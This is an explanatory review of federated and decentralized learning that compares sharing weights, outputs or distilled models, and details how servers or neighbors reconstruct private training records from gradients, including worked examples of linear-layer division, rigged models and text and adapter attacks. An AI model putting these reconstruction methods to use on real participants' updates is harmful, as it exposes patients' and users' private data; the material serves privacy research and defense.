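# Sharing weights or sharing outputs in federated and decentralized learning: privacy leakage and the cost of removing a participant

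## What participants exchange and who sees it

Federated learning lets organizations or devices train machine-learning models together while each keeps its own data. Usually a central server sends out a model, the participants train it on their own records, and the server combines what they send back. In decentralized learning there is no server, and the participants exchange messages directly. The name "federated learning" comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a Google paper written with phones in mind, since they hold private photos and typed messages. Researchers have since applied the same methods to hospitals and banks.

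*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) names cost, privacy and regulation as obstacles to pooling biomedical data. The total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems. *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019) estimates that a typical US hospital has perhaps a few dozen MRI images for a particular disease. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues predicted readmissions from hospital records that they had split among simulated sites. Federated training did better than training at each site alone, and training on the pooled records did better still.

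Participants keep their raw records and share something computed from them, which can be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the model's predictions, or a small model that imitates it. The choice affects how much an observer can learn about the private data and how hard it is to remove a participant's contribution later.

Suppose ten hospitals each hold labeled medical images that fall into ten classes. Each hospital trains a classifier with 11.2 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-18, a standard image network. All ten also hold the same 5,000 unlabeled public images, and they train for 100 rounds.

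### Sharing weights

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. A round begins when the server sends the current weights $w_t$ to the participants. (With millions of phones the server would pick a random sample each round; ten hospitals can all take part.) Participant $k$ trains from that starting point on its own data. It takes a small batch $b$ of examples, computes the gradient of the loss, which is the slope of the error with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

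$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After one or more passes over its data the participant sends its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server, which averages them in proportion to the number of examples behind each:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. A hospital with 3,000 of 20,000 images counts for 15 percent of the average that sets each parameter of the new model, and the next round starts from that model.

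In gradient sharing, each participant computes one gradient $g_k$ over all its data at $w_t$ and sends it to the server, which updates the model: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$. McMahan and colleagues note that this gives the same result as averaging the weights after each participant takes one local step. They preferred many local steps because this reduces the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

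Sending weights instead of gradients hides much less from the server than one might expect. The server already has the weights $w_t$ that it sent out, so it can subtract the weights $w^k_{t+1}$ that participant $k$ returns and divide by the learning rate $\eta$. After a single plain gradient step, the result $(w_t - w^k_{t+1})/\eta$ is exactly the participant's gradient. After many such steps, it is the sum of the gradients from all of them.

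Averaging weights works only when the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two networks was a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore sends out one common model every round, and every participant has to use the same architecture.

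A network without a server replaces the one grand average with many local ones. In the algorithm that Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analyzed, each participant $i$ fetches its neighbors' weights, mixes them with its own, and takes a gradient step on its own data:

$$x^{(i)}_{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x^{(j)}_t - \gamma\, g^{(i)}_t$$

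The entry $W_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ measures how strongly participant $j$ influences participant $i$, and is zero if they have no link. The matrix is symmetric, and each row sums to one. If the ten hospitals form a ring and each weighs itself and its two neighbors equally, every nonzero entry is 1/3. What hospital 1 learns in one round reaches hospitals 2 and 10 in the next round, and all ten hospitals within five rounds.

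Lian and colleagues designed their method for speed. A central server has to communicate with every machine, whereas a machine in a ring communicates with only two, and on slow networks their method ran up to ten times faster than centralized training. For privacy, the ring mostly changes who sees each hospital's weights. Hospital 2 receives hospital 1's own weights, whereas under federated averaging it would receive only an average over all ten hospitals.

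### Sharing outputs

Output-sharing rests on knowledge distillation, the training of one model (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher). A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T=1$, and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at $T=2$. Flattening makes it easier to learn from the small probabilities, which carry a lot of information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a good model that, shown a photograph of a BMW, assigns only a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far larger one than to "carrot".

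Write $p_i(T)$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_i(T)$ for the student's. A common form of the distillation loss is

$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log\frac{p_i(T)}{q_i(T)} \;-\; \lambda \log q_y(1)$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the correct label $y$ and drops out when the examples have no labels. The gradients of the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

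An experiment by Hinton and colleagues helps explain why this can work on data that nobody trained on. They trained a small network to imitate a large digit classifier on a set of images from which they had removed every 3. After they corrected a single bias value, the small network recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's outputs on the other digits. This suggests that hospitals can learn from each other by sharing outputs on public images, but also that those outputs can reveal something about their private images.

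FedMD, the scheme of Li and Wang, turns distillation into a protocol for a group. It runs as follows:

1. Each participant trains its own model to convergence on the public dataset, and then on its private data.
2. Each participant computes its logits $f_k(x_i)$ for the public examples and sends them to the server.
3. The server averages them, $\tilde f(x_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x_i)$, and sends the average back.
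4. Each participant trains its model to approach the average on the public examples.
5. Each participant trains for a few more passes on its private data, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Step 1 of FedMD uses the public dataset's labels. The ten hospitals' public images are unlabeled, so the hospitals would begin with their private data alone, but the exchange itself needs no labels. To limit traffic, Li and Wang drew a new random subset of 5,000 public examples each round. They averaged raw logits without applying the softmax. This is still close to distillation, because Hinton and colleagues showed that at high temperatures distillation amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' logits, provided each set averages to zero.

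Li and Wang tested the scheme with ten participants, each with a different convolutional network and some with as few as three private examples per class. In the hardest test, a participant whose only examples of large carnivores were wolves also had to classify lions as large carnivores, which it could learn only from the others. Across the tests, collaboration raised test accuracy by about 20 percent on average, usually to a few percent below what the same models reached when trained on everyone's pooled data.

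Two later protocols keep this cycle and change the averaging. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2020) introduces DS-FL, which uses unlabeled public data and sharpens the averaged predictions with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1, because participants with very different data produce an average too vague to learn from. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) replaces the plain average with a robust one that discards outlying predictions, so that a few participants who deliberately send bad values cannot ruin everyone's model.

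### Sharing a distilled model

In a third form, each participant trains a full model on its private data and keeps it. The participant then trains a small model to imitate the full one on non-private examples, and shares the small model's weights. In the decentralized system HDUS, participants send these small models, called "seed models", to their neighbors.

The shared weights here belong to a small model that was never trained on private records. This model depends on the private data only through the full model's outputs on the non-private examples, so it can reveal no more about that data than those outputs would. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory which states that computing on a message cannot add information about its source. A practical advantage is that the recipient gets a working model that can run on any input, without needing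 a shared public dataset.

A system that uses distillation may still expose participants' weights. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, proposed FedDF, in which participants send their full weights and the server distills the received models into one, using unlabeled or generated data. This fuses models better than averaging does. In one test with very uneven data, classifying small photographs into ten classes, FedDF reached 75 percent accuracy in 39 rounds, while federated averaging needed 325. The server still holds every participant's weights, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the exchanged models may leak what they have memorized.

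In *Decentralized Federated Distillation with Protected Pruned Models in Few Global Epochs*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues, each participant sends a "proxy model" to the next one in a ring. The participant makes this proxy by removing weights from its privately trained model. In the paper's tests, heavier pruning generally made attacks less successful, with some loss of accuracy. But the pruned model is still a product of training on private data, so the privacy argument for distilled models does not apply to it either.

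### What the messages weigh, and what else decides the choice

A weight or a logit normally takes 4 bytes. In the ten-hospital example, a message containing 11.2 million parameters is 44.8 MB, while one containing 10 logits for each of 5,000 images is 200 kB, or 224 times smaller. The table assumes a distilled model with half a million parameters.

| What one hospital sends | Size per message | Sent over 100 rounds | What the recipient can do |
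|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or a gradient, to a server | 44.8 MB | 4.48 GB | Run the private model and inspect its inside |
| Weights, to two neighbors in a ring | 44.8 MB | 8.96 GB | The same, at each neighbor |
| Logits on 5,000 public images | 200 kB | 20 MB | Read the private model's answers on those images |
| Weights of a distilled model | 2 MB | 200 MB | Run and inspect the small model only |

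Itahara and colleagues likewise report savings of up to 99 percent compared with federated averaging, but the ratio depends on the task. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the logits would come to 20 MB and the advantage would shrink to a little over twofold. Every hospital also has to receive the public images once. Uncompressed, 5,000 color images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 750 MB, far more than all the logits that one hospital sends.

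Sharing outputs also lets each participant choose its own model design. Logits for ten classes have the same format whatever network produced them, so one hospital can run a large model and another a small one, and neither has to disclose its architecture. But Li and Wang found that much weaker models, such as simple two-layer networks, tended to lower the whole group's performance unless the server gave their predictions less weight.

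One drawback of sharing outputs is that it usually requires a public dataset. Xiao and colleagues note that a suitable, high-quality one is hard to find in medical image analysis, where hospitals would want to use this approach. In an older variant that needs no public dataset, participants share only their average output for each class, computed on their own data. Itahara and colleagues explain that this fails when classes are unevenly distributed across participants, because a participant that holds only one or two classes soon predicts their labels with near certainty. The others then learn little from its averages beyond the labels they already have.

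Sharing outputs instead of weights can also reduce accuracy. Chang and colleagues compared the two in 2019 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 participants who held 2,500 images each. Participants training alone reached 66.8 percent accuracy, Cronus, which shares outputs, reached 80.1, federated averaging 88.4, and training on the pooled data 90.2. Sharing outputs thus achieved a little over half of the gain from pooling, and federated averaging nearly all of it. Federated averaging was much more vulnerable to attack, however. A single malicious participant reduced its accuracy to 11.3 percent, close to guessing, while Cronus still reached 78.0 percent with 15 malicious participants and 16 honest ones. The loss from sharing outputs when no one is malicious evidently varies, since Itahara and colleagues found that their output-sharing method, DS-FL,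 matched or beat federated averaging, though on easier tasks and with smaller networks.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) give more recent figures from a set-up very close to the hospital example. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, they trained ten ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 public images per round and varied how unevenly the classes were split among the participants.

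| Data across participants | Alone | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 54.6% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Moderately uneven | 46.1% | 75.4% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| Very uneven | 22.8% | 60.6% | 45.0% | 42.2% |

Collaboration helped in every case, and uneven data hurt every protocol. Part of FedMD's lead probably comes from its initial training on public data. When Shi and colleagues took the public images from a different collection, the lead over DS-FL in the moderately uneven case fell from about 7 points to 2.5. Hospitals whose public images have no labels will likely get results closer to those of DS-FL and Cronus. The comparison leaves out federated averaging, so it does not show what the hospitals would lose by not sharing weights.

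### Who can look, and what there is to fear

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*, distinguish passive attackers, who follow the protocol and study the messages they receive, from active attackers, who alter messages to extract more information.

The passive attacker that researchers study most is the honest-but-curious server. In plain federated averaging, ten hospitals training for 100 rounds send it 1,000 snapshots of individual models. It has white-box access to them, meaning that it can examine every weight and every intermediate calculation. Under output-sharing it has black-box access and sees only the models' outputs, but it usually selects the public images that the models process in each round. Shi and colleagues count this selection as part of following the protocol, so a server can add an image of its own choosing to the set and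 still qualify as honest.

A malicious server also changes the model or the protocol. Weight-sharing gives it more control than output-sharing does, because participants load whatever weights it sends and then train on private data. With output-sharing, it can falsify the averages or pick unusual images, but it never sets the weights of a hospital's model directly.

Participants can also be observers. In a ring, a neighbor receives individual weights, just as a server would. Under federated averaging, a participant receives only the average. This gives some protection in a group of ten but none in a group of two, where a hospital that knows how many images each side holds can subtract its own part and recover the other's weights exactly. Secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the messages, and differential privacy, which adds noise to them, limit what these observers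 can learn.

A participant may worry about three things. The most dramatic is reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers training examples, or recognizable approximations of them, from what was sent. Researchers call this gradient inversion when the attacker starts from a gradient or a weight update. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a text model's input is a list of which words occur, the nonzero entries of its gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the sum of many gradients from a dense image network to be harder to attack, but not safe.

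Membership inference is a more modest attack and needs much less information. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If hospitals train a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's scan was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

The remaining worry is withdrawal, which can be a problem even without an attacker. A hospital may leave the group, or a patient may ask for deletion. Li, Gou and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Distillation* that European data-protection law grants a right to deletion. McMahan and colleagues argued that the server has no reason to keep updates once it has applied them, but deleting the stored updates does not undo their effect. Under federated averaging, the departing hospital's weights went into the common model in the first round, and the other nine hospitals have built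 on that model in every round since. Under FedMD, its logits went into the averages that the other nine trained their own models to match.

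## Reconstructing private data from shared weights and gradients

A gradient describes how a model should change to fit particular examples, so it contains information about them. In one common type of layer, an attacker can recover an example by dividing one part of the gradient by another. In other cases, the attacker has to search for data that would have produced the same gradient, and researchers disagree about how often that search succeeds on modern networks. Shared predictions also leak information about private data, but in different ways.

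### Division in a linear layer

In a linear (or fully connected) layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias: $z = w \cdot x + b$. If $\ell$ is the loss, the chain rule gives the neuron's two gradients on a single record $x$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

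The weight gradient is the record multiplied by $\partial \ell/\partial z$, and the bias gradient is $\partial \ell/\partial z$ itself. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore returns the record exactly, as long as the bias gradient is not zero. The attacker does not need to know the label or anything about later layers.

Suppose a record has three features, and the server receives the weight gradient (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and the bias gradient 0.4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record, (2, −1, 3).

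Now suppose the participant computes its gradient on two records together. The second record is (0, 4, 1), with a bias gradient of 0.1, so its weight gradient is (0, 0.4, 0.1). The server receives only the sums, (0.8, 0, 1.3) and 0.5, and their ratio is (1.6, 0, 2.6). This is neither record. It is a mixture, four-fifths the first and one-fifth the second, because each record counts in proportion to its bias gradient. (Averaging over the batch instead of summing halves both totals and leaves the ratio unchanged.)

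Many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, a function that outputs zero whenever $z$ is negative. A record that makes $z$ negative doesn't activate the neuron, so it adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. If only one record in a large batch activates a neuron, the division still returns that record exactly.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that the division yields the original input only if the linear layer comes first in the network. In ResNet-18, the hospitals' image model, the only linear layer comes last. Its gradient gives the server the 512 features that the earlier layers computed from an image, or a mixture of such features, rather than the image itself. Models for tables of patient data, however, often begin with a linear layer.

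Mixtures are still useful to an attacker. Every neuron's mixture combines the same few records, so mixtures from many neurons define a small subspace that contains all of them. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, restricted their search to this subspace, which improved reconstructions substantially in some settings. A moderate overestimate of the batch size generally did no harm, so the attacker does not need to know the exact size. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have recovered exact records from batches of up to 200 without tampering with the model. These methods need fewer records in the batch than there are features in each record, which is usually true of images but rarely of tabular data.

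### Searching for data that fits the gradient

The more general attack works on any network whose gradient the attacker can compute. The attacker knows the weights $w$ and the observed gradient $g$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Infer the labels $y$ from the gradient, which is usually easy in small batches without repeated classes.
2. Start with a dummy image $x$ of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient that the model would produce on the dummy image.
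4. Change the pixels slightly so that this gradient moves closer to $g$, and return to step 3.

The attacker repeats this thousands of times to solve

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; D\big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x, y),\; g\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between the two gradients, either by their squared difference or by the angle between them. The term $R$ penalizes images that look unnatural, for instance because neighboring pixels differ too much, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

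*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) traces this objective to Zhu and colleagues, who recovered training images from a small, shallow network in 2019. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues compared gradients by angle instead of distance, added the penalty on unnatural images, and attacked deeper networks at higher resolution. Both attacks showed that raw gradients can reveal training images, though the networks and settings were much simpler than current ones.

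Guo and colleagues studied what makes reconstruction harder. They derived a bound on the reconstruction error in which one term grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values in an image. Going from 32-by-32 to 224-by-224 pixels multiplies that term by 7, and going from one image to 64 multiplies it by 8. The bound is only a rough guide for deep networks, because the proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which they don't have. In experiments, reconstructions were also worse with larger batches, higher-resolution images, deeper networks and better-trained models. An attack on ResNet-50 with a single image did worse than one on the smaller ResNet-18 with a batch of 64.

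Repeated labels also make images harder to reconstruct, because images of the same class produce similar gradients. Guo and colleagues reconstructed a batch of four small photographs with a structural similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical images) when the labels were all different, and 0.41 when they were all the same. The ten hospitals' data has only ten classes, so every batch of more than ten images contains repeated labels.

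### How well the search works on modern vision networks

Valadi and colleagues tested the attack on networks closer to those used in practice, in a study they have since revised. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and gave it nearly every advantage. It knew the labels, each participant took a single local step, and most tests used a batch of one image. For each network in the main comparison, they ran 30 attacks from different random starts and tuned the attack's settings.

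They also strengthened the attack by using statistics from batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale each layer's activations by their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch, and the network keeps a running average of them for later use. Participants usually send the running averages along with the weights. The new average is typically 90 percent the old one, which the server sent out, and 10 percent the current batch's value, so the server can solve for the batch's statistics. If a running mean was 0.50 when the server sent it and 0.53 when it came back, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The search then favors dummy images that produce the same statistics.

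| Network | Images and batch size | Normalization during the update | Recognizable reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard design | Small photographs, 16 | Batch statistics | No |
| ResNet-18, standard design | Small photographs, 16 | Fixed averages | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalization before each convolution | Small photographs, 16 | Batch statistics | Yes |
| Swin-T | 224 by 224 pixels, 1 | Per image | Partial |
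| Swin-T | 224 by 224 pixels, 2 | Per image | No |
| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T | 224 by 224 pixels, 1 | Mostly per image | No |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | Everyday scenes, 1 | Batch statistics | No |
| YOLOv8-nano | Everyday scenes, 1 | Fixed averages | Faint |

The attack failed on two other object detectors, RetinaNet and DETR, in every setting. Whether it worked also depended on the order of operations inside a ResNet-18 block and on the kind of normalization. Normalization matters because when a network normalizes with the current batch, its gradient depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way.

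A failed attack may mean that the gradient lacks the information, or only that the search got stuck. To help distinguish these, Valadi and colleagues built a probe that takes about a tenth of the computation of one attack. It follows a straight line from random noise to the true image. At intervals, it compares how much closer together the gradients get after a step toward the true image and after each of ten random steps of equal length. The score is the share of cases in which a random step brings them closer than the step toward the true image does. YOLOv8-nano scored 0.97 with batch statistics, so the objective gave an attacker almost no guidance. With fixed averages it scored 0.00, and the attack worked.

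A low score does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. Versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small photographs scored 0.09 and 0.01, yet both resisted. When the researchers started the attack from a partly corrupted copy of the true image, the result was only as good as that copy. Many different images probably fit these networks' gradients about equally well. At 224 by 224 pixels, the probe gave 0 for every network, including the resistant ones, so it adds nothing to the high-resolution results in the table.

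Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images this way is improbable in modern, performance-optimized vision systems under an honest-but-curious server, even with a batch of one. Their evidence supports this for the networks they tested, but they tested only images, with one target image per setting. In the ResNet-18 tests, even successful reconstructions had very low similarity scores (0.054, against 0.041 for a failure), so they judged success partly by eye. They also excluded attackers with a learned prior, such as a network trained on similar images. GradViT, an earlier attack with such a prior, reconstructed 224-by-224 images from vision transformers.

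The most important limit for hospitals, which Valadi and colleagues acknowledge, is that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks at low resolution, sometimes with normalization before the convolution, and these resemble the designs that leaked. The ten hospitals' standard ResNet-18 belongs to the safer group only while they train it with batch statistics. Freezing the normalization layers, a common choice when fine-tuning on small batches, would move it to the riskier group.

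Other researchers still treat inversion as a proven danger. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, November 2026) proposes a defense and tests it on chest X-rays, among other images. It cites an attack called CI-Net as evidence that inversion works even with fairly large batches. But Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net succeeds only on networks with sigmoid activations, which modern networks seldom use, and fails with ReLU. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to judge the risk by the most vulnerable network or a typical one. That choice has practical consequences, since a Swedish hospital pilot went no further after a regulator raised the risk of inversion.

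### A server that rigs the model

A malicious server can make batch size almost irrelevant to data reconstruction. Diana and colleagues showed this on tabular data with a network whose first layer is linear, with 1,000 neurons, followed by ReLU.

The server gives all 1,000 neurons the same weights and different biases. Each neuron switches on for the records whose weighted sum exceeds its threshold, so the thresholds divide the batch into slices by weighted sum. The server also sets the later layers so that their ReLUs never change state, so each record's signal reaches the first layer scaled by a factor that the server knows. The server divides out these factors, then takes the difference between the gradients of neurons with neighboring thresholds. Records that switch both neurons on cancel, leaving only those in the slice between the two thresholds.

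In the numerical example, suppose one neuron switches on for both records and its neighbor only for the first. The server receives the weight gradients (0.8, 0, 1.3) and (0.8, −0.4, 1.2), with bias gradients 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0, 0.4, 0.1) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives the second record, (0, 4, 1).

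The server still has to know whether a slice holds one record or a mixture. It could tell by looking at an image, but a mixture of two table rows may look like a real row. The main contribution of Diana and colleagues is a test that determines whether a slice holds a single record. In the next round, the server divides the slice into finer ones and randomly changes the last layer's weights, which gives each record a new multiplier. If the finer slices hold one record each, the old slice's gradient must be a combination of their gradients.

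Suppose the multipliers of the two records change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.2. If the new cut separates the records, the server obtains (0.6, −0.3, 0.9) and (0, 0.8, 0.2). The old slice, (0.8, 0, 1.3), equals four-thirds of the first plus half of the second, so the test succeeds. If the records still share a slice, the server obtains (0.6, 0.5, 1.1), and no multiple of that equals the old slice, so the server cuts again. Diana and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding errors, the test gives the right answer with probability 1 when the records in the slice are linearly independent.

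They attacked a participant with 2,048 census records from a dataset used to predict income. The server recovered every record in 11 rounds and certified them all in the twelfth, with no false reconstructions. The best earlier method took 20 rounds, even when given a helpful setting that a real attacker could not know. After four rounds, that method had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and no way to tell them apart. The new attack also recovered all the records in a house-price dataset. On smartphone motion data, rounding errors kept it from recovering every record.

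The attack assumes that participants load whatever parameters they receive without checking them, that the network starts with a linear layer, and that the server knows the range of each feature. The main experiments also assume that each participant sends a single gradient computed over its entire dataset. The server does not need sample data or any change to the network's architecture.

Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because participants can detect them. They tested an older attack that inserts an extra layer into the network. It recovered 60 of 64 small photographs from a single batch, but any participant who compared the architecture with the agreed one would notice the extra layer. The attack by Diana and colleagues is less conspicuous, but its first layer has 1,000 neurons with identical weights, which is still easy to spot. A hospital that runs a few automatic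 checks on each incoming model would probably catch this attack, but might miss a better-disguised version.

The hospitals' convolutional network does not start with a linear layer, so this attack does not apply to it directly. A malicious server can instead alter the weights so that one image dominates the batch's gradient, then run the optimization attack on that image. Guo and colleagues found that batch size made no difference to an attack of this kind, although high resolution and deeper networks still made it harder.

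### Local steps and averaging

Most attacks assume that a participant sends one gradient. Under federated averaging, a hospital with 3,000 images and batches of 32 takes 94 steps in one pass over its data. The server can recover only the sum of the 94 gradients, and it never sees the weights at which the hospital computed the last 93.

Guo and colleagues conclude that this by itself resists the optimization attack, but their results on small photographs are less reassuring. They compared a server that replays the local training with the correct settings, one that uses the wrong settings, and one that treats the whole update as a single gradient. With batches of 16, the similarity scores were 0.51, 0.40 and 0.15 after one pass, and 0.53, 0.35 and 0.13 after five. The extra passes gave no protection against the server that knew the settings, and in a hospital consortium the server usually sets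 the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes. Guo and colleagues judged even the best of these reconstructions unsatisfactory.

Newer attacks target updates made over several training steps. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) treats the update as a sum along a path from the weights the server sent out to the weights it got back, and estimates that sum from gradients at several points. The server therefore does not have to treat the hospital's training as one large step.

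Local steps weaken the malicious server's attack but do not stop it. Diana and colleagues gave a participant 1,024 income records and attacked it for 30 rounds. With two local steps (one pass in batches of 512), the server recovered about 804 records correctly and produced 182 false ones. In the hardest setting, with 40 local steps (five passes in batches of 128), it still recovered about 259, a quarter of the records, and produced 27 false ones.

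Averaging over participants has the same effect on the gradient as a larger batch. The average of ten hospitals' updates combines information from all their records, so the optimization attack is much less likely to succeed for an observer who sees only that average. Averaging therefore helps against the other hospitals, but not against the server in plain federated averaging.

### Text and fine-tuning adapters

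Text is in one respect easier to reconstruct than images, because an attacker can test every possible word. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each by a vector, its embedding. The first attention layer multiplies these vectors by a weight matrix, so each column of the matrix's gradient is a mixture of the embeddings in the batch, much as in the linear layer. The DAGER attack checks every token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose embeddings lie in the span of these columns. This works well until the batch holds about as many tokens as the embedding has dimensions. The columns then span nearly the whole embedding space, so every token passes.

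*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) exceeds that limit for an honest-but-curious server. Its attack shortlists plausible tokens and uses the language model to build candidate sentences from them. It then computes each candidate's gradient and picks the small set of sentences whose gradients add up most closely to the observed one.

They measured success by how much of the original text the reconstruction reproduces in order, on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens, their attack scored 76 and DAGER scored 32. On short review sentences, the scores were 93 and 87. Their attack recovered some readable text even from batches of 128. On the smaller GPT-2, reconstructing a batch of 16 long reviews took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The attack also recovered substantial text after several local training steps.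 Valadi and colleagues' finding that inversion is improbable for modern image models therefore does not apply to language models.

Organizations that fine-tune large models often share much less than the full gradient. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a participant freezes the pretrained model and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to a frozen weight matrix. A rank-16 adapter for a 768 by 768 matrix has 24,576 weights, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier text reconstruction attacks mostly assumed that participants train the whole model.

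The smaller gradient does limit DAGER, which works on LoRA updates only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank of the matrices. That rank is typically between 1 and 64, so a single paragraph may be too long. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this limit by assuming a malicious server that also supplies the pretrained model. The server puts large values in the vectors that mark each token's position and sets the frozen layers to pass tokens through unchanged. Each column of $B$ then receives a gradient dominated by one chosen token. A layer can reveal at most as many tokens as the adapter's rank, so the server reads different positions from different layers. The attack works on images as well as text.

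The weak point in this arrangement is the download. Sami and colleagues note that users often download pretrained models without formally verifying them. Participants could remove the server's main tool by getting the model from an independent source and comparing its checksum, although the server could still alter the adapters.

Without such tampering, images in LoRA training seem safe only at higher resolution. Guo and colleagues recovered small photographs and faces from vision transformers fine-tuned with LoRA, but failed at 224 by 224 pixels. Smaller models leaked less, perhaps because their adapters have fewer parameters. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested the same kind of model with 16 private images per participant and two to eight local steps. On small photographs, an attack using a generative image model improved as the number of steps grew, while attacks using optimization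 alone did not.

### When neighbors see individual models

Decentralized training removes the server, but the attacks need only someone who sees individual updates. In the ring of ten hospitals, hospital 1's update is:

$$x^{(1)}_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(x^{(10)}_t + x^{(1)}_t + x^{(2)}_t\big) - \gamma\, g^{(1)}_t$$

To isolate the gradient $g^{(1)}_t$, hospital 2 needs every other term in the equation, and the only one it may lack is hospital 10's weights. In the first round it knows those too, because all the hospitals start from the same weights. It can then compute hospital 1's exact gradient with one subtraction and a division by $\gamma$, as a server would. In later rounds it can do the same if hospital 10 cooperates by sharing its weights.

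A dishonest neighbor can also manipulate another hospital's weights. If hospital 2 wants hospital 1 to hold some chosen weights $v$ after the first round, it can send $3v - 2x_0$ instead of the common starting weights $x_0$. The average is then $v$, and hospital 1 ends up with $v$ minus its own small gradient step. This gives hospital 2 nearly the control a malicious server would have, although it can no longer isolate hospital 1's next gradient exactly without hospital 10's weights.

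*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) presents attacks in which a participant reconstructs data from others to which it has no direct link. Each message is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the attacker can work back to individual gradients and then apply ordinary gradient inversion to them. A hospital that trusts both its neighbors can therefore still leak data to a hospital further around the ring.

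Neighbors can use secure aggregation to hide their individual weights from each other, so that hospital 2 learns only the sum of its own weights and those of hospitals 1 and 3. This gives little protection in a ring, because hospitals 2 and 3 can cooperate and subtract their own weights from the sum to get hospital 1's. With a central server and a sum over all ten hospitals, nine hospitals would have to cooperate to do the same.

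*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies harder cases, in which the cooperating participants know neither the individual weights nor the proportions in which the protocol mixes them. These participants pool the sums they received, which combine the same hidden models differently because each participant has different neighbors. The paper shows that recovering the individual models from these sums amounts to the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. This problem is hard in general, but networks with few links produce easier instances, which standard lattice methods can solve.

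In tests on images, tables and text, Yu and colleagues recovered participants' original updates and used them to reconstruct training data. In the first round, the attackers obtain the updates directly. In later rounds, they obtain only the models between rounds of mixing, which are harder to turn back into gradients.

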